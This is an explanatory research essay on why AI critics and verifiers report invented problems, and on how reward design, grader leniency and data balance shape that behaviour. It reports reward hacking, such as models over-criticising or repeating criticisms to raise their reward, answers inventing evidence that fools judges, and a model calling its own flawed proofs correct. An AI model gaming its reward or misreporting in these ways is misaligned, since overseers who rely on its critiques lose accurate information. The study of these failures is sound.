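Finally, the model could repeat the task with permission to run the code. If the model raises false alarms mainly because it can't check the code, they should fall sharply once it can. If it still reports a bug after its own test shows that the failure doesn't occur, inability to check the code is no longer a good explanation.

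## Do human raters and reward models favour critics that find something?

Training could teach a critic to report problems on little evidence if the people or models scoring its critiques prefer those that report something. The best-documented case is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from the GPT-4 family of models to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* how they trained it and how often it invented bugs compared with people and ChatGPT.

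### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

To make most of the training data, OpenAI's contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug into each, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged program, three written by models and one the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor recorded on a form whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a "fake problem". The contractor also rated how concise each critique was and how good it was overall compared with the others. OpenAI's instructions were to favour accurate, thorough and concise critiques without nitpicks.

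A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and OpenAI then used its scores to train the critic.

A null report could hardly win one of these comparisons, because the program always had a bug, the contractor knew what it was, and one of the four critiques described it correctly. Any null report was therefore wrong, so the reward model could learn from these comparisons to score such reports low, but it had no examples of how to score a correct one. OpenAI also included some unmodified programs, but contractors had no known answers to check those critiques against.

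*Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a model trained on unbalanced data to judge whether maths solutions were correct drifted towards calling every solution wrong, and that an equal mix of right and wrong solutions fixed this. CriticGPT had some protection against this drift because its raters judged what each critique said, not just its verdict.

OpenAI used sabotaged code because contractors struggle to check obscure claims about ordinary code or to notice what a critique has missed, and because much ordinary code has no severe bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that earlier raters had caught. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters with no known bug to refer to agreed less about which critique was better, which made the reward model worse.

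That is plausible, but every program in the test had a known bug, so a critic that had learned to report no bugs in correct code would have got no credit for it. Also, GPT-4 rather than people did the scoring in this comparison.

Even on sabotaged code, raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. The reward model therefore probably learned how much to reward catching a bug more accurately than how much to penalise a bad comment.

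### A bonus for every comment

A CriticGPT critique is a series of comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code. To get longer critiques without retraining the model, McAleese and colleagues added a search step:

1. The search inserts the mark that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a piece of code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
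3. The search opens a new quotation at the end of each, and the critic writes four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

To illustrate the effect of the bonus with made-up numbers, suppose a critique with three solid comments scores 2.0, and adding a doubtful fourth lowers the score to 1.6.

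| Bonus per comment | Total with three comments | Total with four comments | Critique chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Three comments |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Three comments |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Four comments |

The doubtful comment lowers the score by 0.4, so it is kept only when the bonus is larger than that. The bonus in effect sets the threshold for reporting a problem. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments, and used the four-comment setting as their standard version.

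Every candidate critique begins with a quotation, so the search can't return an empty critique. If the code is sound, the critic could avoid inventing a problem only by quoting a line and writing that nothing is wrong with it.

### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to contain a nitpick or an invented bug. In one published example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a permitted folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name could wrongly pass the program's check. It then criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although writing was not required, and concluded that "these issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the lesser issues.

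Raters seemed willing to tolerate nitpicks and invented bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ones contractors wrote unaided 63% of the time, even though CriticGPT's contained many more of both. Some contractors wrote their critiques by editing CriticGPT's. They often deleted comments and less often added any, and the edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Raters preferred these to the unaided critiques 60% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that removing bad comments made raters like the critiques more.

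This preference may have been reasonable. Each program had a real bug, and a critique that catches it can be worth more than one that misses it, even if the first also reports an invented bug. On code without bugs, a critique could not make up for an invented bug by catching a real one.

Other evidence suggests that raters don't reward fault-finding as such. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search step, reinforcement learning had made the critic more cautious. It was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on natural bugs. If raters had simply liked complaints, training should have made the critic less cautious. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said raters preferred it to ChatGPT partly because it produced fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

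Other factors explain some of CriticGPT's lost thoroughness. ChatGPT had received more training, and CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT was more precise and caught more natural bugs, so it had become better at telling real bugs from false ones. The extra comments in the standard version of CriticGPT came from the bonus, which the researchers chose, and not directly from the raters' preferences.

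McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs was best. OpenAI later chose different balances for different uses. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described a reviewer for working developers that accepts more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to have a high value by this formula:

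value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 25%, the average is 15 − 10 − 15 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing. CriticGPT's bonus, in contrast, was the same for every comment. The newer reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and said nothing about the rest.

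By contrast, when automated checks are used to train a model to write code, Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for the checks to be "over-sensitive", because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms.

### Why did raters mark down "flawless" answers?

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT, without the search step, on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic raised a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

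The gap between 6% and 24% could come from:

- **Detection.** The critique pointed to a real flaw that the contractor would otherwise have missed.
- **Selection.** The critic raised problems mostly in bad answers, which a second contractor would have marked down anyway.
- **Persuasion.** The critique convinced the contractor that a sound answer was flawed.

Selection could explain the whole gap if the critic objected to few enough answers. A second contractor would mark down about 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers without help. If the critic raised problems in 250 of the 1,000, including all 60 of those, the rate among them would be 24% even if nobody read the critiques. If it raised problems in 500, selection alone could produce a rate of at most 12%. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers the critic objected to. Picking out the bad answers would be useful, but it wouldn't show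 that the critiques helped anyone see a flaw.

Critics are also likely to persuade some raters that false problems are real. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators working for Google to correct lists of errors that someone had already marked in a translation. The researchers had added fake errors, each a word or two that three earlier raters had not objected to, labelled as a major mistake. On average, the translators left 13% of the fake errors unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones, though one translator left 79%.

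Those fake errors came without any argument. A written critique might convince more people, or it might give them a specific claim to check and reject. Riley and colleagues also found that translators who started from an AI system's list of errors generally agreed better with double-checked ratings than those who started without one.

Some of CriticGPT's effect was probably detection, since contractors who had its help with buggy code wrote much more thorough critiques. To separate the three effects, researchers could give the same answers to two groups of raters and show the critiques to only one group. The rate in the group without critiques would show how much selection explains. For the answers that only the group with critiques marked down, experts could then judge which flaws were real (detection) and which were not (persuasion).

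### Do people prefer long reviews or harsh ones?

People who judge reviews seem to favour longer ones. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They padded ten paper reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, mainly by repeating text and copying in the paper's abstract. The padded versions scored an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The effect was largest when raters judged whether a review covered everything it should.

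The padding contained no new criticism, so this result doesn't show a preference for invented problems. But a report that finds no problems is usually short, and inventing one makes it longer, so the same bias towards length could favour reports with invented problems.

Raters who hadn't written the paper showed no strong preference for positive or negative reviews. Authors preferred reviews that recommended accepting their own papers, by 1.4 points in matched comparisons.

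*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) gives further evidence that people don't favour criticism. It used people's votes between pairs of peer reviews to estimate how much each feature of a review mattered to them. Criticism got the lowest possible weight, 0.01 out of a total of 9, while the overlap between the review's wording and the paper's got 8.67. Weights couldn't be negative, so voters may even have disliked criticism. Overlap tends to increase with length, so its high weight may partly reflect a preference for longer reviews.

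They trained one AI reviewer on these weights and another on equal weights for all nine features, and judged the second one's reviews more substantial. The second reviewer's reward directly favoured critical sentences, but neither reward measured whether a criticism was true.

### What do reward models and AI judges favour?

Developers increasingly use AI models to score critiques. If the score counts only the problems a critic correctly finds, the critic quickly learns to over-report. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and explain the comparison. At first they rewarded a model for covering as many of a human critic's points as it could. It learned to make too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They switched to a measure that also penalises extra points, but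 after long training the model exploited that too, by repeating the same criticism.

A scoring guide can have a similar bias without counting anything. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward in which an AI judge scores whether a critique is specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive. A correct "nothing found" is faithful, but it gives the reader nothing to act on. An invented problem can be specific and actionable, and it loses points for faithfulness only if the judge notices it is false. The paper also tests a reward that ignores the critique and compares the answer before and after revision. Under that reward, leaving a sound answer alone should earn 0.5, and damaging it should earn 0.

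*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) documents a related failure. Some scoring guides asked for named studies or sample sizes that the judge couldn't look up, so answers with invented evidence scored well. This made up 6% of the recorded cases in which a model exploited its reward. The paper recommends checking the sources or rewarding a model for reporting that evidence is absent.

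AI judges may also favour length, as people do. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer, more elaborate critiques, although longer critiques can be better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges chose vague answers more often than people did. Those were ordinary answers, not critiques, but a vague complaint about "faulty logic" might benefit in the same way.

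The most important question is whether a judge can tell that a criticism is false. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a review comment and the code it referred to, let them search the rest of the project, and asked whether the comment was technically correct. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, accepted 98.7% of the correct comments but rejected only 20.8% of the incorrect ones. By these figures, it accepted about 329 of the 359 comments, and 69% of those were correct, compared with 64% of all the comments. A model that Pan and colleagues trained for the task rejected 37.7% of the incorrect comments.

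A judge like that would reward invented problems even if the scoring rule penalised rejected reports. Suppose a critic gains one point for a report that the judge accepts, loses one for a report that the judge rejects, and gets nothing for a null report. If the judge catches 21% of false reports, an invented problem earns 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 points on average, compared with zero for a correct null report. The penalty would have to be about 3.8 times the reward for an invented problem to average zero as well.

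This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the researchers made 370 of the 435 incorrect comments in *CRJudgeBench* by altering correct ones. For example, they changed "these imports are not used" to "these imports are used", or attached a comment to the wrong lines. Detecting these alterations is a different task from detecting a plausible invented bug.

Other results are more encouraging. *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks whether AI review comments have a basis in the code, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and hit rate) of 0.85 on projects at the software company Atlassian. The scores from CriticGPT's reward model also partly reflected whether reported problems were real. When OpenAI prioritised answers whose critiques scored highly, raters found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

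### A test that seems to be missing

No published test seems to measure how often raters or reward models score an invented problem above a correct report that sound work has no problems. *CRJudgeBench* comes closest, but it presents one comment at a time and never includes a report of no problems. In *Counsel* (2026), people labelled AI critiques of software and customer-service agents and could choose "should not have flagged", but they saw only critiques that had flagged something. Ratings from real use can have the same gap. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a judge trained on developers' thumbs up and thumbs down for AI review comments, but developers have nothing to rate when a review contains no comments.

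The test would need programs known to be correct, ideally through a formal proof. For each program, raters would choose between a report of no problems and a report of a problem that a model had invented on its own. Each program would also have a flawed copy, for which raters would choose between a report of no problems and an accurate description of the flaw. These copies would identify raters who always choose the report of no problems.

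The null report should come in two versions, a bare "nothing found" and one that also lists what the critic checked and is as long as the report of the invented problem. If raters reject only the bare version, the bias is towards length or visible effort. If they also reject the longer one, they either prefer complaints or can't tell that the problem is invented. Letting half the raters run the code would help separate the last two explanations.

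Researchers could give human raters, reward models and AI judges the same test. With about 200 sound programs, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for the invented problem if raters chose it 60% of the time instead of 50%. But even a much lower rate could matter in training, because a critic may learn to invent the kinds of problems that raters fail to recognise as invented.

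## How can a critic be trained to say "nothing found" when that is true?

In reinforcement learning, a critic learns to give the answers that score best. Suppose a report of a real flaw earns 1 point, a false report costs c points, and a null report earns nothing. (This c is a price, not the threshold c in the signal detection formulas.) If a possible flaw has a chance p of being real, reporting it earns on average

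p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is more than zero, and so better than a null report, only when

p > c / (1 + c)

A critic can be trained with a score that adds one point for each real problem it reports and subtracts c points for each false one. With c = 0, the critic does best by reporting anything that has any chance of being real. With c = 1, it should report only what is more likely real than not, and with c = 3, only what it is more than 75% sure is real.

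Suppose a critic has noticed five possible flaws in a program, with a 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being real. The table shows which flaws it should report under different penalties for a false report, and how many of those reports would be real on average.

| Cost of a false report | Threshold | Flaws reported | Real | False | Real flaws left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
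| 1 | 50% | 3 | 2.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.80 |

Raising the penalty for a false report from 0 to 1 removes 1.6 false reports and loses 0.4 real ones. Raising it from 3 to 9 removes only 0.2 false reports and loses 0.8 real ones. The best penalty depends on how the reviewer is used. In the earlier example based on the formula from Trębacz and colleagues, a correct comment saved a developer 50 minutes, net of checking time, and a false one wasted 30. The penalty c is then 30/50, or 0.6, so the reviewer should comment when its confidence in a comment is above 37.5%.

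### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models make up facts. Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets c to zero, so guessing always has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded this way.

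They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty is the rule above solved for c. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but it is 3 by their formula.) Some school and university entrance exams have long penalised wrong answers for the same reason.

Unlike "I don't know", a null report can be the right answer, so a test that marks verdicts right or wrong will reward null reports as long as some of the items are sound. If every item has a flaw, a null report earns no more than "I don't know" would. Most of the programs that McAleese and colleagues used to train CriticGPT had flaws.

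Extending the rule shows what paying for null reports would do. Suppose the work has at most one flaw, a null report earns r points on sound work, and it costs m points on flawed work. Reporting then pays when

p > (c + r) / (1 + c + r + m)

Giving one point for a correct null report raises the threshold for reporting a problem exactly as much as adding one point to the penalty for a false report of a problem. If correct verdicts of both kinds earn 1 and wrong verdicts earn 0, the threshold is 50%.

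The rule works only if the critic's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. If a critic assigns 90% confidence to claims that are right half the time, all of them will pass a 75% threshold.

The grader also has to recognise false reports. If it were as lenient as the best general-purpose judge that Pan and colleagues tested, an invented problem would still score higher than "nothing found" at c = 3. The intended 75% threshold would then have no effect, and the critic would score best by reporting everything.

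### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the flaws as well as the score

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how they trained the part that checks, which they call the verifier. It reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score s′: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's first reward depended on how close it came to the expert's score s:

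R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

reward = R_format × R_score

R_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward already encouraged verifiers to report no problems in sound proofs, since passing a sound proof earned 1 and claiming it had a fatal flaw earned 0. But a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned the full reward even if every problem it listed was imaginary.

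To close this gap, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. It rates a list 0 if none of the problems is valid and 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid it gives a 1, or a 0.5 if the score doesn't fit the problems or the wording is inaccurate. The rating became part of the reward:

reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

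The next table applies these rules to some possible reports, assuming that the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Proof | Verifier's report | First reward | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Names the real error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | Names one real and one invented error, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatally flawed | Names only an invented error, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
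| Fatally flawed | Names no error, scores 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Names no error, scores 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Invents a minor error, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a report that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so only R_score penalises missed flaws.

These rules also discourage long lists. Suppose the verifier is 90% sure of one fatal error and 60% sure of another, and either would justify a score of 0. Naming only the first earns 0.9 on average, while naming both earns 0.75, the average of the two chances, so adding a less certain problem never helps. This does little harm when one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof, but a code reviewer trained this way would learn to leave out real bugs.

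A verifier may also judge a proof to be wrong without being able to locate the error. Under the published instructions, the meta-verifier should give a rating of 0.5 if the verifier scores such a proof 0 and names no error. If the proof is fatally flawed, the verifier then receives half the full reward, whereas it would receive nothing for inventing an error.

With the new reward, the average quality rating of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases. But the verifier can't have improved its rating simply by finding fewer proofs faulty, because the scores it gave the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

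### Labelling a proof correct when nobody finds a flaw

As the proofs got harder, expert scoring became slow. Shao and colleagues replaced it with an automatic process:

1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report that names a problem several times. The report counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score that any report gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
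4. If no report contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets the label 1, meaning correct.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

The process relies on the fact that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

It also treats the absence of confirmed flaws as evidence that a proof is sound, and that evidence is only as good as the search. If each report had a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 64 independent reports would all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the chance were 1%, they would all miss it 53% of the time. Reports from the same model probably tend to miss the same flaws, which would make these failures more common. When every report misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled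 as correct, and the next verifier loses points if it notices the flaw.

Competition results give some evidence that the trained model can reliably report no problems when a proof is sound. On the hardest problems, it wrote many proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones to address the objections. Experts judged that it had fully solved 20 problems from three competitions, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for these 20 problems had passed all 64 checks. A verifier that raised a false alarm on 5% of its checks would pass a sound proof 64 times in a row only about 4% of the time. But the search favoured proofs that the verifier rated highly, so the verifier may raise false alarms more often on other sound proofs.

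At first, when the model had to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore tied 24% of its reward to the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof then earned up to 0.24 if the model identified the flaw and nothing if it called the proof correct. A sound proof that it recognised as sound earned 1.

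### Critique-RL: paying for better answers

People usually want a critique so that they can improve the work, so it seems natural to reward a critic when the work gets better. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this alone trains poor critics. In their experiments, one model answers a maths question, a critic says whether the answer is right and gives feedback, and the first model revises its answer. They began with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school maths problems and tried three rewards for the critic:

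- **Final answer:** 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- **Change:** 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise.
- **Correction:** 1.0 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 otherwise.

The final-answer and change rewards made critics too passive, so they spoiled fewer right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. Critics trained with the correction reward corrected more wrong answers, but they were too aggressive and still risked spoiling right ones.

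An example with partly made-up numbers shows why. Suppose 66% of the first answers are right, which is about what the small model managed on these problems. If the critic endorses an answer, it stays the same. If the critic objects, the model corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones. For a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Endorse every answer | Object to every answer |
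|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Change | 0 | −0.10 |
| Correction | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Such a critic does best to endorse everything under the final-answer and change rewards, and to object to everything under the correction reward.

The same thing happens for a critic with some ability to judge. Under the final-answer reward, an objection raises the expected reward when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds c / (1 + c). Here c is the share of right answers that objections spoil divided by the share of wrong answers that they fix. In this case c is 1, so the threshold is 50%. The change reward has the same threshold, because it only subtracts the correctness of the first answer, which the critic can't influence. Under the correction reward, the critic loses only 0.2 points for spoiling an answer, which has the same effect as lowering c to 0.2 and reduces the threshold to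 17%.

For a given ability to judge, the 50% threshold in this example gives the most correct verdicts. The problem was that the critics did not learn to judge better. Xi and colleagues found that each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one group of answers, either the right ones or the wrong ones, and worsened them on the other, as shifting the threshold would.

Rewarding a critic based on the revised answer is also a weak way to teach it judgement. In the example, the answer stays right after 70% of objections to right answers, so the critic gets full credit for those false alarms.

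One remedy trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on the original answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of what happens afterwards. This directly rewards it for finding nothing wrong with a right answer. In the second, it gets the reward for the final answer plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

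The table gives results for the larger Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct after revision.

| Critic | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts correct | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | n/a | 75.7% | n/a |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
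| Rewarded only through revised answers (CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Two-stage training | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

With the 3B model, a critic that called every MATH answer wrong would have been correct 63.1% of the time. The critic trained on examples was correct 66.5% of the time, only 3.4 points better, so it had learned little about telling right answers from wrong ones. Two-stage training raised accuracy to 82.8%, which is 19.7 points better than calling every answer wrong.

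Rewarding verdicts seems to matter more than which reward is used for improvement. When Xi and colleagues put the correction reward into stage two but kept the verdict reward, the share of correct verdicts fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. When they instead removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage two, the share fell to 77.7%.

Neither stage checks whether the errors the critic describes exist. In stage one, a critic can earn the full reward for rejecting a wrong answer even if it cites an error that isn't there, as DeepSeek's verifier could under its first reward.

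### The mix of sound and flawed work

A reward for correct verdicts can also produce false alarms if most of the training examples are flawed. The verifier in *Critique to Verify* that quickly drifted towards calling every solution wrong was trained on solutions of which about 75% were wrong. Calling them all wrong could therefore earn about three quarters of the maximum reward, compared with only half if there had been equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

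How much the mix of flawed and sound items matters depends on how well the verifier can tell them apart, which signal detection theory measures as d′. On the signal detection scale, the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is −ln(flawed / sound) / d′, where flawed / sound is the ratio of flawed to sound items. The table shows what a verifier using this threshold would do.

| Discrimination (d′) | Flawed share of training data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
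|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 75% | 97% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 93% | 7% |

When most solutions are wrong, a weak verifier does best by rejecting almost everything. Balancing the data between correct and incorrect solutions removes more than half of its false alarms, but raises the share of flaws it misses from 5% to 31%. A strong verifier loses far less of its ability to catch flaws. Most verifiers are weak early in training, which may be why the one in *Critique to Verify* changed so quickly.

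Training on an equal mix of faulty and sound code may still be wrong for everyday use. In the earlier example, only 50 of 1,000 functions were faulty. The strong verifier trained on balanced data would report about 47 of them along with 63 sound functions, so about 42% of its reports would be correct. Training on mostly sound code would raise its threshold for reporting a bug further, but it would also miss more bugs.

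Some critics instead need training to report more errors, because they accept too many wrong answers. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a small model to assess each step of its own maths solutions. After learning from example critiques, it accepted 98.8% of its right final answers but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones. After reinforcement learning that did not reward the critiques, it accepted 95.7% of right answers and caught 21.2% of wrong ones. When the researchers also rewarded correct verdicts on the final answer, it accepted 89.8% of right answers and caught 42.6% of wrong ones.

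By the earlier formulas, d′ was about 0.9 without the verdict reward and 1.1 with it, so most of the change came from a lower threshold. These estimates are rough because the figures are averages over five test sets and each version of the model judged its own answers. Still, they suggest that a reward for correct verdicts can make a critic report more problems or fewer, depending on which mistake it was making before.

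### ReCrit: separate payoffs for correcting and spoiling

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives the criticism, not the critic. The model answers a science question and then gets a comment that challenges the answer, asks the model to check it, or agrees with it. The comment contains no information about the question, so the model has to decide whether its answer has a problem, and keeping the answer is equivalent to reporting that it found none.

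ReCrit scores the change from the first answer to the second:

| First answer | Second answer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one scores 1.6 points less than keeping it, and correcting a wrong answer scores 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong. If the model is sure that its new answer would be right whenever the old one is wrong, c is 1.6 / 1.1, or about 1.45. It should then change its answer only if it is more than 59% sure that the first one is wrong. If the new answer would be right only half the time, the threshold rises to 74%. If only the final answer were rewarded, the thresholds would be 50% and 67%.

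The researchers added the parts of their method to a 9-billion-parameter model one at a time. The table shows the share of all questions on which the model corrected a wrong answer or changed a right one to a wrong one, averaged over three science tests.

| Training | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward that distinguishes the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% |
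| Adjusted payoffs | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Separate model that settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Rewarding the final answer made the model change its answers more often, but the extra corrections and the extra correct answers it made wrong almost cancelled out. With separate rewards and more weight on the second answer, the model corrected nearly three times as many answers as it had before training and made fewer correct answers wrong. It seems to have become better at judging which answers to change, not just more or less willing to change them.

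The last step, in which a separate model read the candidate answers and chose the final one, partly undid this. It added many corrections but also nearly tripled the share of spoiled answers. The complete system spoiled more right answers than the untrained model did, although its final accuracy was higher (55.6% against 45.4%).

The results were sensitive to the size of the small penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong. In one comparison, raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions. Raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced corrections and led the model to change more right answers to wrong ones. The payoffs alone can't explain such a large effect. If a new answer is right half the time, going from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the chance of error at which switching becomes worthwhile only from 74% to 70%.

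### Which remedies reward the null report itself?

| Remedy | Reward for a correct null report | Check on the named flaws | Effect on missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false reports | None | Yes, if the grader can recognise false ones | More misses as the penalty rises |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Full | Yes | Overall score accuracy unchanged |
| Critique-RL | 1 in stage one; in stage two, 0.2 plus 1 if the answer stays right | No | Unclear, because overall verdict accuracy combines misses and false alarms |
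| Balanced training data | Same as for a correctly rejected answer | No | More misses than with mostly flawed data |
| ReCrit | 0.6 for keeping a right answer | None needed, since the model names no flaw | More wrong answers corrected |

The simplest remedy is to penalize false reports, but this only makes it safer for the critic to report nothing. A critic that says "nothing found" gets the same reward whether it checked the work carefully or never looked at it. If the penalty is high and the critic is weak, it may learn to say "nothing found" every time, just as the verifier trained on mostly wrong solutions learned to reject everything.

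Rewarding correct null reports avoids this only if the training data also include flawed items on which a null report scores poorly. The critic then has to tell flawed items from sound ones to score well. DeepSeek's method seems the most complete of these because it rewards correct null reports and also checks the reasons for negative verdicts. For code review, it would also need to give some credit for each additional real flaw, so that the critic doesn't stop after the one it is surest of.

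These experiments used maths and science questions, where an answer key or an expert can usually settle what is right. Training code critics would require many programs known to be sound. DeepSeek's labelling process could provide candidates, since a program is more likely to be sound if many independent reviews turn up no confirmed bug. But those reviews would miss any bug that the reviewing model can't recognise, and training on a program with such a bug would reward the critic for missing it.

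## What do invented problems cost when AI critics help people supervise AI?

AI models now write more code than people can read closely. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside developers, as well as every change made inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues, who built it, argue that nobody can assume AI-written code is trustworthy, since a model may add a serious bug by accident or on purpose. An AI critic can read all of the code and direct people's attention to the parts that need checking.

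Invented problems can undermine this in three ways:

- People waste time on false reports and may stop reading the true ones.
- Sound answers get low scores, which then become bad training data for another model.
- The model under review learns to avoid complaints instead of errors.

### Wasted time and lost trust

False reports have wasted hours of curl maintainers' time. The loss of trust is harder to document. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard even if it works, but they don't measure how often that happens.

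They do report how developers respond to its comments. Developers changed their code after 53% of comments on code written by people, and after 46% of comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These figures don't measure precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or change sound code after a false one. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but that excludes people who didn't react.

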